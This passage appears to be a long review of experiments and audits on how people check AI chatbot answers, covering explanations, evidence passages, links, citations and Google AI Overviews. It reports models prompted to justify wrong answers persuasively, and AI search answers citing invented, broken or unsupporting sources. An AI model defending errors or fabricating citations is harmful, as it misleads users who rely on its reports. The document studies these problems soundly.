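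By the same numbers, explanations would produce more correct judgements in total than passages once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, close to the 70% estimated from the Wikipedia experiment. To do better than the full article, they would need the AI to be right more than about 82% of the time. Both figures again assume that people stay equally watchful when errors are rare.

On that assumption, if 950 answers in a table of 1,000 are right, people with explanations would miss about 30 of the 50 errors and people with passages about 10. But the passage group would also reject about 150 correct answers, against 18 for the explanation group. If rejected answers go to a second checker, catching 20 more errors may be worth the extra work. If they are removed from the table, checking with passages would lose a lot of correct answers.

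### Single facts compared with lists and summaries

The CSIRO team also compared two kinds of answer. The location and the digital technology were simple answers, usually a single fact in a single place. The threats, main finding and recommended actions were "synthesized" answers, meaning lists or summaries that could draw on several parts of the article.

The type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. Synthesized answers were harder for everyone, and on these, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

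Most of the difference in acceptance came from the synthesized answers too. The explanation group accepted far more of them than either other group, and the passage group accepted significantly fewer than the article group. The researchers speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages were too short to confirm everything in it. They made the comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated.

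The capercaillie article shows how this could happen. Sutherland and colleagues describe changes in spring weather in one paragraph and the loss of eggs and chicks to predators in the next. A correct list of threats needs both, but predators come up throughout the article, so word-matching could select three paragraphs about them. A reader who finds the predators but not the weather can assume either that the search missed something or that the AI made something up, and could find out which by checking the whole article.

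A false item on a list is also hard to check from three passages. If the table added "habitat loss" to the threats, no sentence in the article would contradict it. The reader would have to confirm that the article never mentions habitat loss, which requires more than three passages. A reader who rejects every unconfirmed item will catch this error but also reject some correct lists. The passage group roughly fit this pattern, catching the most errors and accepting the fewest correct answers.

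### Automating the search and automating the decision

The CSIRO researchers explain their results with an idea from research on automated equipment. A machine can gather information for a person, or it can also recommend a decision. Automating the gathering often improves people's performance, but automating the decision brings a new risk, because people become less involved in the task, know less about the situation and are slower to notice when the machine is wrong. On this account, the search system only gathered information, so people still had to compare the answer with the text. The AI explanation did the comparison for them, and many accepted the result.

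Participants' ratings are partly consistent with this. The passage and explanation groups found the task about equally demanding, and less demanding than the article group did. The explanation group did not trust their explanations more than the others trusted the article or the passages. But although all three groups checked the same table, the explanation group put more trust in the AI that had supposedly filled it in, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, whereas trust in the supporting information was unrelated to acceptance. Participants gave these ratings at the end, so accepting the answers may have increased their trust, since someone who has just accepted 13 answers out of 15 has reason to think the AI is good.

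The experiment can't establish that the recommendation itself caused people to miss errors. The explanation group saw a recommendation but no text from the article, so its members couldn't check whether the explanation was true, whereas the passage group saw text but no recommendation. Either difference could account for the missed errors. A group that saw both the three passages and a recommendation would have helped to separate the two effects.

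Automated search also has risks, because the reader sees only the three paragraphs it selects. By the estimates above, people given these passages rejected 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article. Search is the safer part to automate if the main worry is missed errors, but this experiment gives less reason to prefer it for users who mostly want to keep correct data.

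### An explainer told to justify the answer

A more specific objection is that the researchers asked the language model to justify the answer in the table, even when it was wrong, but told participants that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore had reason to expect an independent check, but for the planted errors they often got an argument that the wrong answer was correct.

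Some of the model's explanations gave reasons why a wrong answer was incorrect instead of defending it, and the researchers left these in. The 40% of errors that the group caught therefore includes some that people caught by agreeing with the explanation. When the explanation defended the wrong answer, people probably caught fewer than 40% of the errors.

If the model had been asked to decide whether the answer was correct, it would presumably have flagged more of the errors, and people who follow explanations so readily would then have caught more of them. The result is therefore better evidence of how far people follow a one-sided explanation than of how much an honest AI checker would help them. But the risk is not limited to one-sided explanations. In the Wikipedia experiment, ChatGPT could choose either verdict, and people still accepted 65% of its wrong ones, close to the roughly 60%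 of wrong answers that the CSIRO explanation group did not catch.

The CSIRO experiment also had no group that worked unaided. It can show that people with explanations caught fewer errors than people with source text, but not whether they would have caught more with no help.

The researchers also analysed only people who had used the support. They excluded a person's responses to an article if that person never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, and they replaced anyone who had two or more articles excluded. This makes the comparison of the three kinds of support cleaner, but it means the 81% for passages describes readers who opened them for nearly every answer. A checker who opens them only when an answer looks odd would probably catch fewer errors.

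## Whether readers open evidence that is one click away

The CSIRO results cover only people who opened the material they were given. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) let 208 Prolific participants choose whether to open the evidence and recorded what they opened.

Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, a percentage for the system's certainty, and two closed boxes labelled as evidence. Clicking a box revealed a short passage on the same page. The claims came from professional fact-checking websites, and a mid-sized open language model, Qwen2.5-14B, produced the verdicts from the two passages. The researchers chose the claims so that four verdicts were right and four were wrong. In each group, two verdicts had a certainty above 50% and two below, so the percentage did not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. For example,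 the system was 78% certain of a wrong verdict about woodland in Northern Ireland and 31% certain of a right one about windmills.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group got no explanation beyond a sentence repeating the system's verdict and certainty. Another read a verdict explanation, which quoted the passages to justify the verdict. The third read an uncertainty explanation, which described where the passages agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other, and how this affected the system's certainty.

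Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. Warren and colleagues had planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but volunteers in trial sessions often read the passages and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and limited participants to five minutes per claim, hoping both changes would draw attention back to the AI.

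Even so, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none at all.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the passages | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions people said they based on the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 36% | 39% | 32% |

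Both kinds of explanation made people significantly less likely to open all the evidence. Opening a passage does not prove that someone read it, but participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than they named the explanation, the verdict, the certainty or their own knowledge.

### Fewer passages opened, similar reliance

Across the three groups, people accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. If the correct choice is to accept right verdicts and do more research on wrong ones, they chose correctly about 69% of the time, whereas someone who accepted everything would have chosen correctly 50% of the time. The groups' rates of correct choices differed by at most about 1.5 points, and their acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

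Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully whichever explanation they saw. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had access to the passages. Comparing it with the Wikipedia experiment doesn't help much, because participants had different choices. In the Wikipedia experiment, people with both passages and an explanation accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but anyone who rejected a verdict had to commit to the opposite one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who were unsure could safely choose "Do more research".

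The option to ask for more research also makes it hard to say how much under-reliance there was. The instructions described the percentage as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct. Somebody who sees a verdict with 31% certainty and asks for more research is relying on that figure, even if the verdict turns out to be right. People accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, so they were probably being reasonably cautious when they rejected some of the correct verdicts.

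People with explanations opened fewer passages but did not accept significantly more errors, possibly because of how the explanations were worded. For all four wrong verdicts, the explanation of the verdict quoted text that undermined it. The system judged it false that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, yet its explanation quoted a passage calling that claim "backed by evidence". It also accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, though its explanation quoted a statement about only "the vast majority of brands". A careful reader could catch either mistake without opening a passage. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

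An explanation that left out the awkward sentence would give no such clue. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, especially if the documents were longer or more complex. They had edited some explanations to discuss the key text, which a chatbot in ordinary use might not do. The finding that explanations did no harm may therefore hold only when they quote the evidence fairly.

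Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study and adds that people accepted the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% of the others. They were also slightly more confident when they reported using it (5.8 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

The 14-point gap may reflect doubts people had before they used the evidence, rather than an effect of the evidence. People who trusted the system less used the evidence more, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The two acceptance rates also combine right and wrong verdicts, so they can't show whether using the evidence helped people tell which were right.

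### Guessing who wrote the passages

Warren and colleagues removed source names so that participants would not judge a passage by its publisher. They told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many still complained in their written comments that the sources were missing, and some said this made the passages hard to trust fully. A volunteer in the trial sessions had already asked for the source so that she could tell "how trustworthy the evidence is".

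Some participants tried to judge how reliable the passages were by their format and language, and most often by whether they contained statistics. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". But the passages had no source labels that could show whether a source was respectable, so the numbers themselves seem to have made the passages credible.

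The tea-bag claim shows why that is a poor test. One passage states that a single standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics into a cup. It also contains the words "At ORGANIC INDIA, we believe in plastic-free tea bags", and the other passage recommends The Tea Spot's sachets because they are plastic-free. Both passages promote companies that have an interest in making ordinary tea bags sound harmful. Their figures may be right, but a reader who trusted the first passage because of its large, precise number would have overlooked better information about its reliability in the next few lines.

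The passages settled the claim in most cases, because several came from fact-checks and stated the conclusion outright. One called the story of a satanic hotel in Texas "fabricated", and another labelled the windmill claim "Factually Inaccurate". Participants who opened such a passage got a second verdict, from a human fact-checker, rather than evidence to weigh for themselves.

### Searching the web to check a chatbot

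In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer to each question appeared automatically, with links to sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. A button beside each answer opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

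Half the design varied the chatbot's tone. One version answered neutrally, while the other gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a study from 2001, but many pages name Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006 and became more famous for it. Another was which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than any country, but it is a French territory, so the right answer at the time was Suriname. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

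Most people either always checked or never did: 82 visited at least one web page other than a chatbot or AI search summary for every question, 63 visited none, and 54 visited them for only some questions. But when Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 gave answers that the researchers classed as checking under certain conditions.

People were no more likely to visit other sources after a wrong chatbot answer than after a right one, even though checking would be most useful when the answer was wrong. They turned to ordinary web pages more often when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot. Judging questions this way helped them reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones.

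General trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People with high trust visited fewer outside sources and were more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, which is a weak check on its first answer. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, although they treat it as an attitude that people brought with them. Opening a source can change how much people trust an answer, and someone who had just found two mistakes in the chatbot's answers would presumably report less trust in chatbots.

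The chatbot's tone had no significant effect on checking. People agreed with wrong answers significantly more often when the chatbot was warm, with an estimated doubling of the odds. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because agreeing with errors is harmful. However, the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly lower people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options per question, a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

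### Why web pages did not predict accuracy

People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than people who visited fewer, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one sees. Participants mostly wrote that they looked for agreement between sources. Since they had already read the chatbot's answer, one page that agreed with it could be enough for them to stop searching.

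The choice of questions is a simpler explanation, though anchoring may also play a part. The chatbot's wrong answers were the errors that appeared most often in search results, so people who searched could easily find real pages that supported them, and an extra page with the same error would add little. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia. The chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page on the subject also ranked Venezuela above Colombia.

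Some questions were hard to settle even for a careful reader. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009, for France, as correct and the chatbot's answer of 2000, for Estonia, as wrong. They acknowledge that Estonia created a legal basis for internet access first, and that the answer depends on how the law framed it. Participants did worst on this question, and some may have checked thoroughly, settled on Estonia and lost the point. On another question the correct answer was "None", because no investment firm had made the $5 billion commitment described. A search can turn up many similar investments but is unlikely to turn up confirmation that this one never happened.

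The measure of checking was also loose. The extension recorded the page of search results that the button opened, and the typical participant visited one ordinary page per question. Many checks may therefore have been only a glance at the results. The researchers did not record what people read there.

Hardly anyone used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of visits to ordinary web pages, or roughly 20 of 2,000 across the experiment. People who wanted to check its answers preferred to start a new search.

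### Why a second AI did

Visits to other AI sources, meaning other chatbots and AI summaries in search engines, did predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these tools can combine many pages with little effort from the user, and recommend them for checking answers. But when they analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the relationship was significant only for right answers. A second AI that confirms a right answer can stop people from rejecting it, which reduces under-reliance. The experiment provides no clear evidence that a second AI helped people catch errors.

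It is also unclear whether the second AI caused the higher accuracy. Participants who often consult another chatbot may score higher because it helps them, or because they are more careful or better at this kind of question. One way to separate these explanations is to check whether each person does better on the questions for which they consult more AI sources than usual.

Yazan and colleagues compared accuracy both between people and across each person's own answers. People who consulted more AI systems on average were more accurate (p < 0.001). But the same people were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more systems than their own average, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. This suggests that the kind of people who consult several AI systems tend to be more accurate anyway, and that consulting more systems did not itself improve their accuracy.

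The second comparison isn't decisive either, because people may consult more sources on the questions they find hardest, which would hide a real benefit of consulting them. Most participants also never visited another AI source. An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing who gets a second AI's answer.

### How often people click in everyday searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults, who had agreed to let an app record it on their own devices. The study did not ask them to judge any claims. The data cover 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary above or among the results. Most of the summaries (88%) cited at least three sources.

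On search pages with a summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in another 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Part of that difference may come from the types of searches that produced summaries. Summaries appeared in 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. A person who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while a person who asks a question may need only one fact and might not click a link even without an AI summary.

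The 1% may be somewhat too low. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to collect the summaries, which may have changed by then, and kept only the first three links from each. It would have counted a click on a fourth link as leaving Google for another site, unless the link also appeared in the ordinary results. Google has also kept changing how it displays AI summaries, so the rate may be different now.

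Still, even if every recorded click on a summary link or search result was an attempt to check the summary, people checked in only 9% of visits. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people opened an outside page for about 62% of the questions, but that figure includes the search results page, which Pew's users were already looking at. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both passages every time, which is a stricter measure.

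Suppose that, as estimated in the CSIRO experiment, a chatbot's readers catch 81% of its errors when they open the passages and 40% when they read only its explanation. If 64% of readers open the passages, readers overall catch about 66% of the errors. If 1% do, they catch 40.4%, which is hardly more than they would catch with no passages.

Many everyday searches, such as one for a film's running time, need no checking. People may be more careful with questions about their health or money, but Pew's overall figures do not separate these searches from the rest, so the 1% is not the rate at which people check answers that matter to them.

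### Why people check more in experiments

Showing the passages beside the claims probably contributed to the high rate at which people opened them in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. A click revealed a few sentences, so participants didn't have to load a new page or search through an article. Warren and colleagues note that when other researchers gave participants links to outside pages, people clicked in only about 7% to 28% of cases. Those people were also in experiments, so taking part in one is not enough to make most people check. But the tasks also differed, and no group in the Copenhagen experiment got links to outside pages, so it is unknown how much the placement mattered.

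The instructions gave participants further reasons to open the evidence. Warren and colleagues asked them to set aside what they already knew and rely only on the information provided, which left the passages as the only independent check on the AI. After each claim, participants also had to select what they had based their decision on. One option was "evidence", so anyone who had ignored the boxes on the first claim was reminded of them before the second.

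Yazan and colleagues gave participants similar hints. A tutorial introduced their search button before the task began, and the button had the question already filled in. After every question, they asked participants how difficult it had been for the chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot might fail.

Payment affects how much of a burden checking is. Warren and colleagues paid participants a flat £4.50 for about half an hour, regardless of how well they judged the claims. The payment meant that participants had already set aside the time, whereas somebody searching at home usually wants to get back to what they were doing. Paid participants may also worry that careless work will lose them their fee. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus a further ten pence per question for accuracy, but nearly a third of their participants still opened no ordinary web page.

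People who stay in an experiment may also be unusually willing to check evidence. Yazan and colleagues report that most people quit the survey after the introduction because it required them to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the extension recorded the pages they opened, which may have encouraged them to open some, although a few may have avoided being recorded by using another browser window. The researchers removed 32 of the 231 participants, including people who had rushed through while agreeing with the chatbot every time. If none of those 32 had visited an ordinary web page, including them would raise the share of participants who never visited one from 32% to 41%.

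## Links attached to chatbot answers

Readers seldom open the links in a chatbot's answer, but seeing them may make the answer look well researched. This should lead readers to accept more answers, both right and wrong. If readers do open a link and the page bears on the answer, it gives them evidence, which should help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American participants eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. Each question came with a reply from Theta, which the researchers introduced as a prototype AI system similar to ChatGPT, although they had prepared its replies in advance. Half the replies were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation and half included three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never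 learned which replies were right. The researchers asked participants not to search the web, so the links were the only pages they were meant to check.

The questions came from two National Geographic children's books of odd facts. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about 48%). Kim and colleagues tested 32 questions on 50 people who had no help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible than the right one. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%).

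| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Seconds per question when Theta was right | 63 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
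| Seconds per question when Theta was wrong | 53 | 63 | 83 | 86 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as ChatGPT's explanations did in the Wikipedia experiment. Adding links to a bare answer instead raised agreement with right answers by six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the six-point rise is not reported as significant by itself.

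Chatbots usually explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus links. When Theta was wrong, adding links raised people's accuracy from 17.2% to 23.1%, so people with links still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. When Theta was right, adding links raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the larger gain falls just short of statistical significance.

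With only the links and no explanation, people would catch more errors but miss some right answers. On these figures, links alone would give higher total accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta's wrong reply about Brazil was yes, but it then gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it did not. Some readers could catch these errors without opening any links, like the people who noticed GPT-3.5's contradictions.

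### Why the links helped

The benefit depended on the content of the linked pages. To produce the explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. ChatGPT supplied no links, so they gave the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and picked three of its sources at random for each reply. When the answer was wrong, Perplexity could have returned pages that supported it. But the researchers found that all the pages were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, although they could not check every statement.

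For the Brazil question, the links under the right answer led to the CIA's World Factbook and two websites of population statistics. If the wrong answer links to pages like these, a reader can refute it by dividing one number by another. In their written comments, 45 participants said they rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Adding links to a bare answer increased the time per question by about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because people who found a conflict needed time to resolve it.

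Participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% if the reply had no links. Since participants chose whether to open links, some of the 13-point gap between those who did and those who didn't may reflect differences in the participants or their questions.

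Even participants who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recorded the clicks but not what people read, so it's unclear why. One of the three pages alone might not contain the necessary fact. For example, a participant who opened the CIA's page on Brazil would still have needed a figure for the whole continent.

Surprisingly, people who left the links closed also did slightly better than people with no links. The difference could be due to chance, or people who had opened a link and found an error in one of Theta's answers may have been warier on the next question.

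The links also made answers more convincing, even though participants mostly didn't open them. One participant called missing links "a red flag". A bare answer from Theta was a single sentence with no reasons. Adding three links raised the average rating of how well the reply justified its answer, on a seven-point scale, from 2.58 to 4.45 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 3.90 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Participants also became more confident in their own final answers to the questions Theta got wrong, although 68% of those final answers were still wrong.

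In this experiment, the links supplied evidence and also made the answers seem more credible. The evidence had the larger effect on whether people accepted wrong answers, but only because the linked pages were good. Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

They had seen people use sources more actively in an earlier study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One problem involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected the result. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

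### Irrelevant links and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw no citations, one or five with each answer. Some participants saw relevant links, while others saw links that the software picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

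GPT-4 wrote each answer without the citations, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations weren't the sources of the answers. A bracketed number marked each citation, and the web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the number.

Answers with no citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. Trust was significantly higher when an answer had any citations, but not significantly higher with five than with one. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

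One study reported that even random citations increased trust. But the estimated increase over no citations was only about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The 0.27-point gap is also hard to explain. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, and people did that for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Discovering an irrelevant link would have had to lower a rating by nearly three points to produce an average drop of 0.27. Yet answers whose random citations people had checked still got an average rating of 7.55, and checking one did not lower trust in later answers. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from chance differences between the people in the two groups. Each person gave about ten ratings, and the published analysis treats these as independent, which makes such differences look more significant than they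 are. The main effect of citations is roughly 0.4 points, not much larger than this gap.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using a philosophical account of trust as the absence of monitoring, in which people check because they are already suspicious, but the ratings can't show whether the suspicion or the check came first. Ratings did not differ significantly between answers with random citations that people had checked (7.55) and answers with no citations (7.73), so an irrelevant link seems not to have increased trust among people who looked at its address. Participants did not have to decide whether any answer was true, so the experiment gives no accuracy figures.

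### Broken and invented references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of references on a much larger sample. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers generated by Google's AI search. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Other groups saw features such as coloured highlighting of uncertain statements. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and used the average of the five ratings to measure trust.

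Li and Aral found that references raised trust by 0.09 points. This effect is very small, but it was statistically significant and remained so when they compared it with results from randomly reshuffled groups, so it is more secure than the result from Ding and colleagues. Highlighting uncertain statements had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.16 points. When each of the nine topics was analysed separately, references had a significant effect for only three: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs that AI might replace.

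Li and Aral also gave people in the reference group some answers with invalid references, meaning broken links, links to unsuitable pages or invented sources. People trusted these answers about as much as answers with the original references, with an estimated difference of 0.02 points. Li and Aral conclude that a "veneer of rigor" creates trust even when the references are bad.

The test was mild because the researchers replaced only one reference per answer, and on only seven of the nine topics. On the other two, inflation and vaccines, Google's own answers already contained invented references, so people saw the same links in both versions. On the seven topics that did differ, a reader would have noticed the difference only by opening the one bad link. The result is what one would expect if few people did that, and it doesn't show that people who find a broken link go on trusting the answer.

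The text of the answers was also identical in both versions. If the text was true, people who trusted it despite an invented reference were not misled about the facts. Five of the nine questions were policy debates with no agreed correct answer, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. Li and Aral present their findings as evidence that design features can increase trust in inaccurate information, but they varied the accuracy of the references, not the accuracy of the information.

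### What a link can do to a wrong answer

Links reduced over-reliance in one of these experiments and raised trust regardless of quality in the other two, but the three measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same, and Theta's links raised people's confidence while also making them more accurate. Of the three teams, only Kim and colleagues recorded which right and wrong answers people accepted.

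When a chatbot's answer is wrong, the linked page may contradict it, which gives a reader who opens the link a good reason to reject the answer. The page may not mention the point at all, like the random pages that Ding and colleagues used, in which case the reader learns only that the citation is bad. Or the page may repeat the error, as the educational page that lists 13 moons for Neptune would.

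Readers may also reject a correct answer if they check the linked page and find that it doesn't mention the point. None of the three experiments measured whether this happens.

The pages linked in Theta's wrong answers were mostly accurate, so people who opened them had a good chance of finding information that contradicted the answer. Whether links would help as much in ordinary use depends on how often a real chatbot's wrong answers link to pages that contradict them.

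### How often cited pages support Google's AI Overviews

The best recent figures on citation quality are for AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports on searches for 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages its overview cited.

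The researchers classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims. For another 7.0%, the text that the researchers' software could retrieve from those pages did not address the claim (the two figures add up to 11.1% because of rounding). If the claims came from all the overviews, each overview contained about 13 on average, and one or two of those would typically be unsupported. About one claim for every two overviews would be contradicted.

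Claims that the audit counted as unsupported can still be true. Live weather readings, for example, were accurate when Google showed them. A claim can also be true when the cited page contradicts it. If an overview said Neptune has 16 moons and cited the page that lists 13, it would be right, but the audit would count the claim as contradicted. An overview that repeated the page's error would be counted as supported. The error rate of AI Overviews could therefore be higher or lower than the 11.0%.

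By these figures, a reader who opened the links would find that the cited pages agree with about 89 claims in 100, conflict with four and contain nothing retrievable about seven. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 89 are true, so their audit can't show how many false claims a reader could catch this way. The links would expose any errors that AI Overviews made by misreading accurate pages, much as Theta's links did, but not errors copied from inaccurate pages.

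Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of each site and found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites, on average, than the ordinary first page of results for the same search. But a site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim it was cited for. A reader who sees a respected site cited but doesn't open the link therefore has some reason to trust the page, but hardly any to assume that it supports the claim.

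*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), another recent audit, found far worse citations. It examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions, which contained 24,060 statements. Only about half of the statements had a citation that the researchers could use for scoring. HallOumi, an automated judge, rated 47.1% of those statements as supported by the cited text. A further 20.8% of all the statements were factual but had no citation.

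Medical questions may be harder to source than trending searches, but the methods also differed. Xu and colleagues split the text into small claims, while the judge in the medical audit scored statements, and a long statement can fail because the cited page lacks one detail. Automated judges also vary in strictness. The two results, 11.0% and 52.9%, are too far apart to support a single figure for how often AI Overviews' citations fail. Both count text that the cited pages don't support, whether or not it is true.

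### What users want from sources

Greta Warren, who led the experiment with the closed evidence boxes, also studied what people want chatbots to show them. For *When Should I Trust This?*, a project with Meta, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. Everyone in the survey and experiment used AI chatbots at least once a month.

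The interviewees wanted sources that were easy to find and attached to particular claims. They liked designs that showed an excerpt from the source page, because they could see which part of the answer came from the page without reading all of it. They also tended to prefer a section that opens inside the chat rather than a pop-up window. They disagreed about how many sources were enough. One suggested at least ten good ones, while others thought a single credible source would do.

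Interviewees also saw problems with links. One said that she would click on a link, but probably not if she was in a rush, because checking was extra work. Others doubted that a chatbot would find the right pages, and some had followed links to websites that did not exist. One of these people still said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

In the survey, 94.7% of people said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time but not always. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. These self-reports contrast with Pew's browsing records, in which people hardly ever clicked a link in an AI summary. People may check chatbot answers more often than search summaries, or they may overestimate how often they check.

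The experiment tested whether statements of a chatbot's confidence and signs that it had sources help people judge its answers. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering, correctly or incorrectly, a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Below the answer, some participants saw a confidence rating, some saw small icons representing sources, some saw icons with wording about how far the sources agreed, and some saw nothing extra.

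Participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment mostly tested whether the presence of sources makes an answer seem credible. The icons had little effect. Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw icons trusted the chatbot significantly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw nothing extra. Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between any two versions. The differences in trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, as one would expect when people no longer have to guess.

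Warren and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small because participants did not have to act on the answer or compare several designs. The result is compatible with Li and Aral's, because an effect as small as theirs would be hard to detect in an experiment that divided its participants among six versions, three topics and right or wrong answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that merely seeing sources increases people's trust only slightly. The stronger effect in the experiment with Theta may be due to its bare one-sentence answers, which gave people nothing else to judge by.

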